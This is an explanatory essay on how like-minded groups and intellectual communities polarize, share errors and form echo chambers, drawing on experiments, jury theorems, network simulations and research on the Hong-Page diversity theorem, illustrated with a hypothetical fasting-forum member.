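| Task | Discuss a government immigration plan for 30 minutes by video | Discuss policy issues with briefings and access to experts | Chat by text for up to 15 minutes, then vote on how much money to keep and how much to give to a refugee charity |
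| Main result | Like-minded groups polarized compared with mixed ones | Groups became more extreme 45% of the time | Like-minded groups did not become more extreme |

Hobolt and colleagues asked people how strongly they supported the immigration plan on a scale from 0 to 10. Conservatives started at an average of 7.8 and Labour supporters at 2.2. Compared with people in mixed groups, Conservatives in like-minded groups became 0.54 points more favourable and Labour supporters 0.65 points less favourable, which widened the gap between the parties by about 1.2 points.

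That difference could mean that like-minded groups became more extreme or that mixed groups became more moderate. Another 66 people watched a short video about the plan without discussing it, and their views changed about as much as those of people in the mixed groups. So most of the difference seems to have come from the like-minded groups, although 66 people are too few to be sure. Feelings about the parties, however, moved in opposite directions in the two kinds of group. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one grew by about 2 points on a 100-point scale in like-minded groups and shrank by about 3 points in mixed ones.

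The participants were almost twice as likely as the general public to have a degree, but education made no clear difference to the effect. An intellectual community therefore shouldn't assume its members are too well educated to polarize.

Luskin and colleagues, including James Fishkin, studied Deliberative Polls, a method Fishkin devised. Organisers recruit a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing materials, and alternate between small-group discussions and question sessions with experts. Across 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue, groups moved on average about 0.2 points towards the middle of a ten-point scale. Individual participants moved by an average of 2 points, but in different directions. The result shows that discussion doesn't always polarize people, but it provides little evidence about like-minded groups, because random assignment made most of the groups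 mixed.

Jachimowicz and Puppe tested like-minded groups. Each participant had ten points, worth 50 cents each, and first decided alone how many to keep. The researchers then formed the groups, which chatted and voted, and each participant decided alone again.

| Average points kept | Alone, before | Group vote | Alone, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded selfish groups | 9.0 | 7.2 | 8.6 |
| Like-minded generous groups | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
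| Mixed groups | 6.2 | 5.5 | 6.1 |

The selfish groups had little room to become more selfish, and the amount they kept would probably have fallen somewhat by chance, because the researchers had picked people whose first choices were high. But their private preferences hardly changed. They went back to keeping 8.6 points afterwards, which chance wouldn't explain. It seems more likely that they were reluctant to argue openly for keeping money from refugees, even among others who had done the same.

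The studies differ in too many ways to say exactly why their results differ, but the proposed causes of polarization suggest some reasons. Balanced briefings supply the arguments that a like-minded group would miss. Moderators at Deliberative Polls discourage people from announcing which policy they favour, while the facilitators in the British experiment began by asking everyone for an opinion, which gave people positions to compare with their own. The British participants also had a party to be loyal to, and most people in like-minded groups realised that the others voted as they did. The German students had no such shared identity, and they had to make a joint decision about money. Even when a majority was enough, 29 of 37 groups voted unanimously.

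The rules of a discussion probably matter a good deal. Grönlund and colleagues found in 2015 that like-minded groups could become less extreme after discussing immigration under stricter rules than those in the British experiment, which covered the same subject. Later work by some of the same researchers suggests that the rules were the reason.

Most voluntary intellectual communities seem closer to the British experiment. Their members choose one another's company, state their views in public, and often call themselves by a shared name. Some communities also expect members to present the other side's case fairly, which may help the way balanced briefings do.

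### From half an hour to ten years

The experiments put strangers together for a few minutes to a few days. Members of a diet forum may talk to the same people for ten years, and different causes of polarization would have different effects on them over that time.

If a one-sided pool of arguments causes the polarization, most of the change should come early, because a newcomer eventually hears all the regulars' arguments. Social comparison could shift views for much longer, since each member who tries to be slightly more extreme than the others moves the average that everyone else is trying to exceed. People who mistake repetition for new evidence could become more confident every year without learning anything.

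Some evidence suggests that influence builds up over time. *Heterogeneous peer effects of college roommates on academic performance* used data on 5,272 undergraduates who kept the same roommates until they graduated, and found that roommates' grades became more alike the longer they lived together. This is evidence about grades rather than opinions, though, and shared conditions such as noise and late nights could also have made the grades more alike.

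Groups may also become more open to dissent over time. Aldag suggests that members of mature groups feel secure enough to challenge one another. If so, experiments on strangers would exaggerate the pressure to conform in long-lived groups. But a long-lived community can lose the members who would have dissented.

US federal appeals judges, who usually decide cases in panels of three, provide rare evidence about people who work together for years. Glaeser and Sunstein report that in politically contested areas of law, Republican appointees vote more conservatively on all-Republican panels, and Democratic appointees vote more liberally on all-Democratic panels. Researchers have found this in more than twenty areas of law. The judges are experts who have heard many of the arguments before, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation.

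Still, people may vote with a group without agreeing with it. An outnumbered judge may go along with the others to avoid writing a dissent, just as members of Leana's groups accepted solutions they privately doubted. Disagreeing with the regulars on a forum can also be more trouble than it is worth, so the nurse might find more doubters in an anonymous poll than in the comments.

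## When members' errors are shared: numbers, diversity and who talks to whom

An anonymous poll would show the nurse how many of the forum's members really believe that fasting slows ageing, but not how strongly their agreement supports the claim. If a thousand people formed their view by reading the same popular book, their votes may carry little more information than the book does.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

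The classic argument for trusting large numbers dates from 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet published his jury theorem. It concerns a group that chooses between two answers by majority vote. Each voter has the same chance p of being right, p is more than a half, and whether one voter is right makes no difference to the chance that another is. Under these conditions, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one (if both have an odd number of voters), and its chance of being right approaches 100% as it grows. For n voters,

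chance that exactly k are right = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people from n. Adding this up for every k above n/2 gives the chance that the majority is right. If 101 voters are each right 55% of the time, their majority is right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 such voters, the figure is 99.9%. But if each voter is right only 45% of the time, the majority of 101 is right just 16% of the time, and more voters would make it worse.

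Independence can fail even if the voters never speak to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists common causes that push votes the same way, such as shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and shared conditions like a noisy room. One juror's wrong verdict is some evidence that a witness lied convincingly, and therefore that the other jurors are wrong too.

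Suppose all the voters rely on the same evidence, which is sound 80% of the time and misleading 20% of the time. Each voter has a 65% chance of being right when the evidence is sound and a 15% chance when it is misleading, so each is still right 55% of the time overall. A majority of 101 voters is almost always right when the evidence is sound and almost always wrong when it is misleading, so it is right about 80% of the time. Increasing the number of voters to 1,001 or a million leaves that figure about the same.

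Applying the theorem separately to cases with sound evidence and cases with misleading evidence does not save it. Votes are independent within each kind of case, but in the misleading cases each voter is more often wrong than right, which breaks the theorem's other condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence, and says that realistic problems almost never satisfy both conditions at once. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove a more modest theorem, in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. On their account, education and deliberation matter more than they do in Condorcet's version. In the example, making the evidence sound 90% of the time would raise the majority's accuracy from 80% to 90%, while adding another thousand voters would not improve it.

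### Counting independent opinions

Many questions call for a number rather than a yes or no. If n people make errors that are equally large on average, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, then

effective number of independent opinions = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

A thousand members with an error correlation of 0.2 count as about five independent people.

| Error correlation | 10 members count as | 1,000 members count as |
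|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 19.6 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

The effective number of independent members never exceeds 1 ÷ ρ, where ρ is the correlation between members' errors, however large the group becomes. If that correlation is 0.2, a forum that grows from ten members to a thousand gains the equivalent of about one and a half independent people.

The formula also shows when a less able crowd can beat an able community. The typical error of a group's average is

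group error = individual error × √((1 + (n − 1) × ρ) ÷ n).

Suppose a community has 1,000 able members. Their typical individual error is 8, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, so the group error is about 4.4. A crowd of 1,000 less able people has a typical individual error of 12, but they come from many backgrounds and their errors have a correlation of only 0.05. The crowd's group error is about 2.7, so its average is more accurate than the community's, even though its typical member is much less accurate.

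Individual members of the community are more accurate than individual members of the crowd, and so are groups of up to seven, but from eight people on, the crowd is more accurate. To match a crowd of 1,000, the community would have to reduce the correlation between its members' errors to about 0.11 or make its members considerably more accurate. It could also ask the crowd and take the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the groups' errors are unrelated, that midpoint has an error of about 2.6, slightly better than the crowd alone.

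These correlations are invented, and a community can't estimate its own correlation from how much its members agree, since people also agree when they are all correct. It would need a record of members' numerical predictions to see how often they err in the same direction on the same questions. Selection probably raises the correlation, because people who arrive with similar training and reading tend to overlook the same things.

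Influence also raises the correlation between members' errors, but talking gives people information too, which is presumably why the Good Judgment Project's teams did better than its solitary forecasters. Suppose discussion cuts the able members' individual error from 8 to 6 but doubles the correlation from 0.3 to 0.6. Each member becomes more accurate, but the error of the group's average rises from 4.4 to 4.6. Joining the discussion would therefore improve a member's own view, but an outsider who wants the group's average should ask for it before the discussion.

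### Can diversity beat ability?

The formula applies to averaging estimates, but groups can also work on a problem together, each person building on the others' answers. There too, it may help to have people who get stuck in different places. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, reported that a team chosen at random from a diverse population of intelligent problem solvers beat a team of the best individual performers. They supported the claim with a computer simulation and a mathematical theorem, which critics have attacked on different grounds.

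In the simulation, a problem is a ring of 2,000 points with random heights, and a higher point is a better answer. Each solver has three step sizes, such as 4, 12 and 5. The solver checks whether the point four steps ahead is higher and moves there if it is, then does the same with twelve steps and with five. It repeats this until none of the three step sizes reaches a higher point. In a team, the next solver starts where the last one stopped, and the team continues until no member can find a higher point.

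Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) reran this simulation in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* with step sizes from 1 to 12, which allow 1,320 different solvers. On 1,000 random rings, teams of the nine best solvers reached an average height of 92.5 out of 100, and teams of nine random solvers reached 94.8. The random team won 97.6% of the time. The best solvers did worse together because they were so alike. On one ring, all nine used steps of both 4 and 12, and together they had only five of the twelve step sizes. Nine random solvers would have about eleven.

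The theorem is a separate argument. Its main assumptions are these:

- Everyone agrees which of two answers is better, and no solver ever makes an answer worse.
- No solver can reach the best answer from every starting point.
- Whenever the current answer is not the best one, someone in the pool can improve it.
- One solver is better on average than all the others, and any number of copies of that solver achieve no more than one.

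The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, argues that the conclusion does little more than restate these assumptions. Suppose there are six solvers, one for each face of a die. If we pick a team by rolling the die fifty times, with copies allowed, it will almost certainly include all six solvers, who together always find the best answer. If we instead roll the die 10,000 times and keep the fifty best solvers, they will almost certainly be fifty copies of the same one, who sometimes fails. The first team does better, but real teams aren't chosen this way. Thompson also found that the theorem was false as originally stated, because it did not rule out ties between answers.

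Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, takes the criticism further. Hong and Page had presented their result as relevant to whether an organisation should hire the 20 applicants with the best test scores or 20 at random. Romaniega points out that the theorem compares one imperfect solver with a group that contains everyone needed to beat that solver, usually including that solver. When the random group is large enough, it also always agrees unanimously on the right answer, which real committees don't. Romaniega then changes the assumptions so that members can block one another's suggestions and the diverse group gives up a little ability, and proves that ability beats diversity. He doesn't claim that this theorem applies to society either, but it shows how much the result depends on the choice of assumptions.

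Defenders have answered some of these criticisms. Page showed in 2015 that an extra condition about ties repairs the theorem. Grim and colleagues add that the main support for the claim was always the simulation, which does not need the theorem's strict conditions. That seems right, so the theorem itself should count for little as evidence.

Thompson also objected to the simulation. When she built teams to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, they did worse than the median random team. She concluded that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists had known about for decades. Grim and colleagues replied that the measure was the problem, because it counts (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different even though they contain the same steps. When they built teams to cover as many step sizes as possible, those teams clearly beat the random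 ones. So the advantage seems to come from variety in what members can try.

How far this applies outside the simulation is less clear. On a random ring, a solver's success doesn't predict how it will do on the next ring, so the "best" solvers are just the luckiest. Grim and colleagues made the rings smoother by giving random heights to only some points and joining them with straight lines. Good solvers then tended to stay good from one ring to another, as real experts do. Once the random points were more than about four steps apart on average, teams of top performers beat random teams, though only narrowly (0.760 against 0.756 in one case). Random teams won again when the researchers allowed a wider range of step sizes, and increasing team size also favoured random teams.

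*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another replication, is harsher, concluding that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when. Page's own case rests partly on two simpler points that one can accept without the theorem. In an interview with Farrell, in *Diversity isn't just about justice*, he rejected the assumptions that ability has a single dimension and that a group's ability is the sum of its members' abilities.

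The least realistic assumption for a community like the diet forum is probably that everybody recognises a better answer when someone offers it. A statistician who joins the forum may see what is wrong with the case for fasting, but this helps only if the regulars can tell she is right.

### What happens when people see one another's estimates

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested how social influence affects a crowd's accuracy. In a Zurich laboratory, 144 students in groups of 12 sat in cubicles and estimated six facts about Switzerland, such as its population density and its number of murders in 2006. They estimated each fact five times and earned money for getting close. Between rounds, they saw the group's average on two of the questions, everyone's individual estimates on two others, and nothing on the remaining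 two.

When students could see others' answers, their estimates moved closer together, but the group's collective estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The students did become more confident. An identity known as the diversity prediction theorem helps to explain the pattern:

squared error of the group's average = average squared error of its members − diversity,

where diversity is the average squared distance between the members' estimates and the group's average. Suppose people on a certain diet lose 4 kg, and three forum members guess 2, 5 and 8 kg. The members' average squared error is 7, their diversity is 6, and the squared error of their average, 5 kg, is 1. After seeing one another's guesses, they revise them to 4.5, 5 and 5.5 kg. Their average squared error falls to about 1.2 and their diversity to about 0.2, but their average is still 5 kg.

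Two of the three members are now closer to the truth, and nobody is further away. An outsider may be worse off, however, because the new guesses run only from 4.5 to 5.5 kg, which excludes the truth. The original guesses ran from 2 to 8 kg, which included the truth and gave a fair idea of how uncertain they were. In Lorenz and colleagues' data, too, the truth tended to move from the middle of the range of estimates towards its edge.

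Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, reached a more favourable conclusion about influence. They randomly assigned more than 1,300 people to groups of 40 and asked them to estimate things such as the number of calories in a plate of food. In decentralised networks, everyone had the same number of neighbours and saw their average answer. In centralised networks, one person was connected to everybody else and so had far more influence. People in a control condition saw nobody else's answers. Influence made the group's average more accurate in the decentralised networks, but in the centralised ones it tended to pull the group towards the central person's answer, whether or not that improved accuracy.

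The decentralised groups improved because people who were closer to the truth tended to revise their answers less. Suppose a meal has 400 calories. Half of a large group guess 420 and move 20% of the way towards the answers they see, while the other half guess 600 and move 60% of the way.

| What members see | More accurate half | Less accurate half | Group average | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
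| Nothing | 420 | 600 | 510 | 110 |
| The group's average | 438 | 546 | 492 | 92 |
| A central member who says 600 | 456 | 600 | 528 | 128 |
| A central member who says 420 | 420 | 492 | 456 | 56 |

The average improved in the second row only because the better guessers moved less than the others. If both halves had moved equally far towards the group's average, it would have stayed at 510. It would have got worse if the people who were most wrong had moved least, which may well happen on a forum whose most committed members have built their reputations on a claim.

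The bottom two rows show why relying on a central figure is risky. A community organised around a founder whom everyone reads could do better than any decentralised group if the founder is right, and much worse if the founder is wrong. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, regards centralisation as the key network feature for crowd accuracy.

Centralisation can't explain why the Zurich groups failed to improve, though, because all 12 students in each group had an equal say in what the others saw. Part of the difference is in emphasis, since the collective error in Zurich did fall slightly, especially when students saw the average. With only 24 combinations of group and question in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement.

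The starting estimates mattered too. Most students guessed too low, while a few guessed far too high. Switzerland had 184 people per square kilometre, and the median guess was 130, but the ordinary average was 2,644. A student who had guessed too low got closer to the truth by moving a little towards that average, but overshot by moving a lot. For this reason, Lorenz and colleagues judged the groups by the geometric mean, which extreme guesses affect much less. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reproduced an earlier experiment's results with a mathematical model, and concluded that whether influence helps a crowd depends on how diverse and accurate the crowd is to begin with. *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds* attributes the conflicting results to both the centralisation of the network and the spread of the first estimates.

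### When less communication helps

Unlike the students in Zurich, who couldn't look anything up between rounds, researchers can gather new evidence, and what they choose to investigate depends on what they already believe. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed in 2007 that, for this reason, sharing results too quickly can harm a research community.

In Zollman's model, researchers choose between an established treatment that works half the time and a new one that may be better or worse. Each researcher tests whichever treatment currently looks better, shares the results with certain colleagues, and updates by Bayes' rule. If the new treatment is better but early results make it look worse to everyone, nobody tests it again and the community never discovers the mistake.

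Suppose ten doctors think a new treatment works either 55% or 45% of the time, and consider the two equally likely. The true figure is 55%. Each doctor tries it on ten patients. If they pool all 100 results, there is a 13% chance that fewer than half of the patients recover, in which case all ten doctors give up on the better treatment for good. Now suppose they split into two groups of five that share results only within the group. Each group has about a 20% chance of giving up, but the chance that both do is only 4%. As long as one group continues, it can collect more evidence and eventually tell the other.

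The drawback of separation is about a 32% chance that exactly one group gives up and treats its patients with the inferior option for a while. Zollman's simulations had the same trade-off. Communities in which each researcher heard from only a few colleagues found the truth more often than fully connected ones, but took longer.

Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found that less contact helps only when the problem is hard, with few researchers, small studies and little difference between the options (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017). If each of the ten doctors treated 100 patients instead of ten, the chance that the pooled results would mislead them all would be less than 0.1%, so keeping the groups apart would gain them almost nothing. A voluntary community that discusses small, noisy studies of modest effects is closer to the hard case. But most forums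 don't run trials, so limiting contact between their members wouldn't protect any experiments.

Experiments with people have produced conflicting results on whether groups do better when information spreads quickly. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, ran 256 online games in which groups of 16 searched for a good solution to a complex problem and could see their neighbours' results. Groups whose networks spread information quickly did better, even though the problem was of a kind thought to favour slow networks. Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, found the opposite in a task where progress depended on combining different innovations. Their fully connected groups settled on similar solutions too early, and partly connected groups made more progress. Whether a community should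 slow its communication therefore seems to depend on whether it needs several lines of work to survive long enough to be combined.

The effect of links between communities also depends on how people respond to what they hear. In *The Spread of Beliefs in Partially Modularized Communities*, Goldstone, Dubova and colleagues (2023) simulated 200 people in several communities who chose among ten opinions of differing quality. Suppose nine of someone's neighbours hold an opinion worth 1 and three hold an opinion worth 2. A person who adds up the values favours the first opinion (9 against 6), while a person who averages them favours the second (1 against 2). Adding worked better overall, because individual choices were partly random and an opinion's popularity helped to indicate its quality. More links between communities improved the opinions of people who added but worsened those of people who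 averaged.

Popularity looks better here than the formula for shared errors suggests. The simulated people could see exactly how good each neighbour's opinion was, so popularity partly reflected quality. On a forum where nobody can check an opinion's quality, the popular one may just be the one that was posted first.

### What distrust does to accuracy

In Zollman's model, everyone believes the results that colleagues report. Weatherall and O'Connor, in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, changed this, so that people trust evidence less when it comes from someone who disagrees with them. When a colleague reports a result,

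credence that the result is real = 1 − d × m × (1 − prior probability of the result),

with a minimum of zero. Here d is the distance between the two people's beliefs, and m is how strongly people mistrust those who disagree. If d × m is 1, the credence equals the prior probability, so the report makes no difference. If it is higher, people either ignore the report or, in some versions of the model, treat it as evidence for the opposite.

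The distance d covers beliefs about more than one question. Suppose the nurse has a credence of 0.6 that fasting slows ageing and 0.9 that sugar is the main cause of weight gain, while a researcher who studies fasting has credences of 0.7 and 0.1. If only fasting counted, d would be 0.1 and the nurse would largely believe the researcher's results. When both questions count, d is √(0.1² + 0.8²), or about 0.81. With m at 1.5, d × m is about 1.2, so their disagreement about sugar stops her from learning anything from the researcher's work on fasting.

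Weatherall and O'Connor ran the simulation 1,024 times for each combination of settings. When everyone trusted everyone equally, the groups always reached agreement. As mistrust increased, they more often split into camps with stable, opposing beliefs, and beliefs about unrelated questions became correlated. So the clusters that Joshi and Hedden argued about can form even when neither side reasons better and there is no shared ideology or leader to copy.

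Mistrust also made beliefs less accurate. In groups that split, the share of people who were wrong rose towards half as mistrust increased. Only people who believe in the better option test it, so those who reject it distrust the people whose evidence would correct them. A very small amount of mistrust slightly improved accuracy, probably because it slowed learning in the way that Zollman had found helpful.

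In one version, half of the group was certain from the start that a claim was true and the other half was certain that it was false. Weatherall and O'Connor point out that because these beliefs never changed, they could equally stand for a social identity, such as party membership. People still split along the same lines on a new, unrelated question, and chance determined which side reached which answer. Membership of an intellectual community could presumably have the same effect if its members trusted one another's evidence more than outsiders'.

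The model assumes that everyone reports real, unbiased data, so it makes distrust look worse than it is. The nurse is right to discount a trial by a company that sells fasting kits. But she discounts it because the company has an interest in the result, which is a better guide to reliability than whether its staff agree with her about sugar.

### Evidence from scientific communities

Scientific fields resemble voluntary communities in that researchers choose their subjects and collaborators, and scientific claims are sometimes easier to check. In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (2019), Valentin Danchev, Andrey Rzhetsky and James Evans compared 51,292 published claims about how drugs affect the activity of particular genes with the results of a large automated testing programme. The claims came from 3,363 articles.

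Claims that appeared in a single paper matched the programme's results 19% more often than chance would predict. Claims that several papers supported matched them 45% more often than chance, although with large uncertainty (roughly 22% to 74%), so agreement between papers was some evidence for a claim.

Among 2,493 claims with at least two published findings, those supported by a centralised community, where the same authors appeared on many papers and used similar methods, were less likely to hold up than those supported by independent teams with varied methods. This is consistent with the formula for shared errors, under which three papers with an error correlation of 0.6 count as about 1.4 independent papers. But the researchers did not assign claims to communities at random, so centralised groups may have studied effects that were harder to reproduce. The automated tests also used particular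 kinds of cells under particular conditions, so a claim that did not match their results could still be true in other cells or conditions.

Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin came closer to an experiment in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They studied life-science research areas after the deaths of 452 eminent scientists who were still active, and compared them with similar areas whose leading figures had lived. Because these early deaths had little to do with the state of the field, the comparison shows how a dominant scientist's presence affects it.

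After a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published less in the area, while people who had never worked with the star published about 8% more. The additional papers came mostly from outsiders to the area rather than from rivals already working in it. These papers drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

Few of the stars seem to have kept outsiders away by controlling journals or grants. More likely, outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure in the star's own field. They were less likely to enter a field where the remaining researchers formed a close-knit group or the star's collaborators held influential positions, so a community can stay closed after its leader has gone.

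Citations measure influence rather than truth, and a popular new direction could be another shared mistake. Still, the newcomers' work was widely cited as soon as they were willing to do it, which suggests that these areas had been missing ideas that other scientists valued. Nobody working in them could have noticed this by counting how many colleagues agreed with the star, because the people who might have disagreed were working on something else.

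## Echo chambers: what they are and how common they are

Outsiders who could correct a community may have no effect because its members never hear them, as in the research areas that outsiders avoided while a star scientist was alive, or because members have learned not to believe them. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2018) that these two problems need different remedies and that most discussion of echo chambers confuses them.

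### Missing voices and distrusted voices

Nguyen calls a social setting an epistemic bubble if it leaves out relevant voices. Nobody has to intend this, and everyone inside may be reliable. Nguyen imagines someone whose whole social network consists of intelligent, trustworthy professors of aesthetics. They would hear all about new developments in opera and avant-garde art, but might not notice that the country was sliding into fascism. People in a bubble also hear a lot of agreement. This can make them overconfident if they forget, as a member of one of Suen's clubs might, that the group formed because its members agreed.

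In an echo chamber, members trust one another far more than they trust outsiders, whom they see as unreliable, dishonest or malicious. To belong, a person must accept certain core beliefs, including the reasons for distrusting outsiders. Nguyen adapts this definition from Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella's research on the American talk radio host Rush Limbaugh. Limbaugh attacked the mainstream media as a whole, gave his listeners a private vocabulary, and answered opposing views in ways that cast doubt on the integrity of anyone who held them. Jamieson and Cappella found that his listeners' beliefs could survive frequent contact with other viewpoints.

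A community can be both a bubble and an echo chamber, to different degrees. An outsider's argument may change the minds of people in a bubble because they have no particular reason to dismiss it, whereas people in an echo chamber already have such a reason.

### How criticism becomes confirmation

Outside criticism can strengthen an echo chamber if its leaders have predicted that criticism. When it arrives, followers discount it because they expected it, and they trust the leaders more because the prediction came true. Nguyen credits the philosopher Endre Begby with analyzing this tactic, which Begby calls evidential preemption.

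Suppose two people are each 80% confident that fasting slows ageing. One belongs to a forum that never mentions doctors' objections, and the other to a forum whose founder often warns that doctors will attack fasting because they profit from illness. Both then read a doctor's article against fasting. They agree that such an article had a 10% chance of appearing if fasting works and doctors are honest, 90% if fasting works and doctors are hiding it, and 70% if fasting doesn't work.

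| | In the bubble: before | After | In the echo chamber: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fasting works and doctors are honest | 75% | 29% | 10% | 1% |
| Fasting works and doctors are hiding it | 5% | 17% | 70% | 81% |
| Fasting doesn't work | 20% | 54% | 20% | 18% |
| Total credence that fasting works | 80% | 46% | 80% | 82% |

Both people updated correctly by Bayes' rule, but they reached opposite conclusions because they started with different beliefs about doctors. A second, independent article would lower the first person's credence to 33% and raise the second person's to 85%.

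The founder's prediction was easy to get right, because doctors would probably also criticise fasting if it simply didn't work. The article therefore hardly helps to decide between a cover-up and a false claim, and a careful follower would raise the odds in favour of a cover-up only from 3.5:1 to 4.5:1.

Nguyen's real-world example is Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory that a Washington pizza restaurant was the centre of a child trafficking ring. A believer named Edgar Welch entered the restaurant with a rifle, found no captive children and surrendered. Members of the online forum where he had learned of the theory decided he was a paid actor, and took this as further evidence of the conspiracy.

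If distrust is the problem, a trusted outsider may help more than additional facts. Derek Black grew up in a white nationalist family and was a young star of the movement's talk radio. At college, most students shunned him, but a Jewish student, Matthew Stevenson, kept inviting him to Shabbat dinners. Black slowly came to trust Stevenson, eventually rejected the movement, and spent years rebuilding his worldview. This is a single case, and Nguyen leaves open how anyone could reliably build such trust.

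### Can an echo chamber be reasonable?

Nguyen thinks people probably create or maintain most echo chambers on purpose, because they are useful for gaining power. But in Weatherall and O'Connor's simulations, groups that ignored one another's evidence formed without anyone planning it. Begby (2022) argues in *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers* that people could enter an echo chamber without any mistake in reasoning.

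Begby defends the nurse's circular reasoning, in which she trusts people who agree with her and then becomes surer because they agree. Nobody can check everything, so she has to rely on other people, and she can only choose them based on what she already believes. She will also notice that certain outsiders disagree with her about almost everything. Begby argues that she may reasonably conclude that they are right less often than chance, and treat their disagreement as evidence that she is right.

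Suppose she has a credence of 0.60 in a new claim and learns that one of these outsiders rejects it. If she thinks the outsider answers 60% of such questions correctly, her credence should fall to 0.50. If she thinks the figure is 40%, her credence should rise to 0.69.

Begby has in mind subjects such as politics, where facts are mixed up with values and opponents try to mislead as well as persuade. In such subjects, trusted allies may be a person's best protection against disinformation. But the step from "often wrong" to "wrong more often than chance" seems weak. As Joshi pointed out about political parties, it is hard to see what would make people wrong so consistently. The nurse's evidence for the 40% figure also consists of the claims she and the outsiders disagree about, so it fails Vavova's test of independence. Begby's argument mainly shows that members may not be to blame for their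 beliefs. It doesn't give the nurse a reason to think those beliefs are true, and Begby accepts that even perfectly rational people can end up further from the truth in a bad setting.

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey, in *Echo chambers, fake news, and social epistemology* (2021), argues that critics of echo chambers should worry about whether people's sources are reliable rather than how many they have. In her view, watching only Fox News is a problem because Fox News is unreliable. Someone who learns about climate change from a good environmental scientist gains nothing by also consulting a climate change denier.

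*What's so bad about echo chambers?* (2023) describes another of Lackey's arguments, that repetition inside a group can carry information. If 200 people share a newspaper article after comparing it with what they already know, the article has passed 200 checks. This is a good argument if people who find a problem speak up. Suppose each reader has a 2% chance of spotting a serious flaw. The chance that all 200 miss it is about 2%, so if nobody objects, the article is probably sound. But if readers who spot the flaw mention it only one time in ten, the chance that nobody says anything rises to 67%.

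*What's so bad about echo chambers?* replies to Lackey that even an accurate echo chamber harms its members, because it keeps them from learning what critics think and how to answer them. A person who believes in climate change for good reasons could still learn where the deniers' arguments go wrong. Missing out on this knowledge is harmful, but less harmful than holding false beliefs.

Lackey seems right that reliability matters most for the nurse, who wants to know whether fasting works. But an echo chamber also shapes its members' judgments about which sources are reliable, so she would need some evidence from outside it.

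### Friends disagree more than they think

People can feel surrounded by agreement even when they aren't. For *Real and Perceived Attitude Agreement in Social Networks*, Goel, Mason and Watts used a Facebook application in early 2008 to ask people for their own political views and their guesses about their friends' views. They could compare guesses with friends' actual answers in 12,163 cases, involving 900 people.

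Friends agreed on 75% of the questions, compared with 63% for random pairs of participants, but people thought their friends agreed with them 80% of the time. People guessed correctly about 90% of the time when they and their friend agreed, but only about 41% of the time when they disagreed. Even close friends who said they discussed politics recognised only 46% of their disagreements.

People seem to have guessed partly from stereotypes of their friends and partly by assuming that their friends agreed with them. They were just as bad at noticing disagreement about silly questions, such as whether a friend would rather fly or read minds. The sample leaned heavily liberal, so it can't show how much Americans in general agree with their friends. But the comparison between people's guesses and their friends' real answers doesn't depend on the sample's politics.

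If the same rate held on the diet forum, a believer who knew eight doubters there would recognise about three of them as doubters. She could therefore think the forum was nearly unanimous when it wasn't.

### Exposure, interaction and trust

Most attempts to count echo chambers look at where people get their political news. Reuters Institute's *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation* reviews this research and estimates that 6% to 8% of the British public live in a partisan online news echo chamber. In a survey of seven countries, about 5% of people in most of them used only news sources that leaned one way. The United States was the only country above 10%. In all seven countries, more people regularly read no online news than relied only on partisan sources.

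The review found no support for the idea of a "filter bubble", in which search engines and social media show people only what they already like. These services generally make people's news slightly more varied. A small minority of strong partisans choose one-sided news for themselves.

In three experiments published in 2023, researchers changed what consenting Facebook and Instagram users saw for three months around the 2020 US presidential election, with the cooperation of Meta, which owns both platforms. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reduced content from like-minded sources by about a third for some of the more than 23,000 Facebook users in their study. This had no measurable effect on how extreme people's views were, how they felt about the other party, or whether they believed false claims. Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the usual algorithmic feed on both platforms with one that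 showed the newest posts first. In another experiment, they removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. Neither change had a significant effect on polarization.

These results count against the idea that one-sided feeds were keeping people's political views in place, but they are weaker evidence about feeds in general. Three months is a short time, most people had made up their minds about the candidates long before, and participants could still get news elsewhere. Even in Nyhan's experiment, people still saw more from like-minded sources than from the other side.

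The experiments also don't settle whether criticism strengthens an echo chamber, since seeing fewer friendly posts is different from reading an opponent's argument. Begby cites a more direct test from 2018, when Christopher Bail and colleagues paid Twitter users to follow an account that shared messages from the other political side. Republicans became more conservative, while Democrats' views did not clearly change. So exposure can backfire, but nobody checked whether the Republicans who became more conservative were the ones who most distrusted outside sources.

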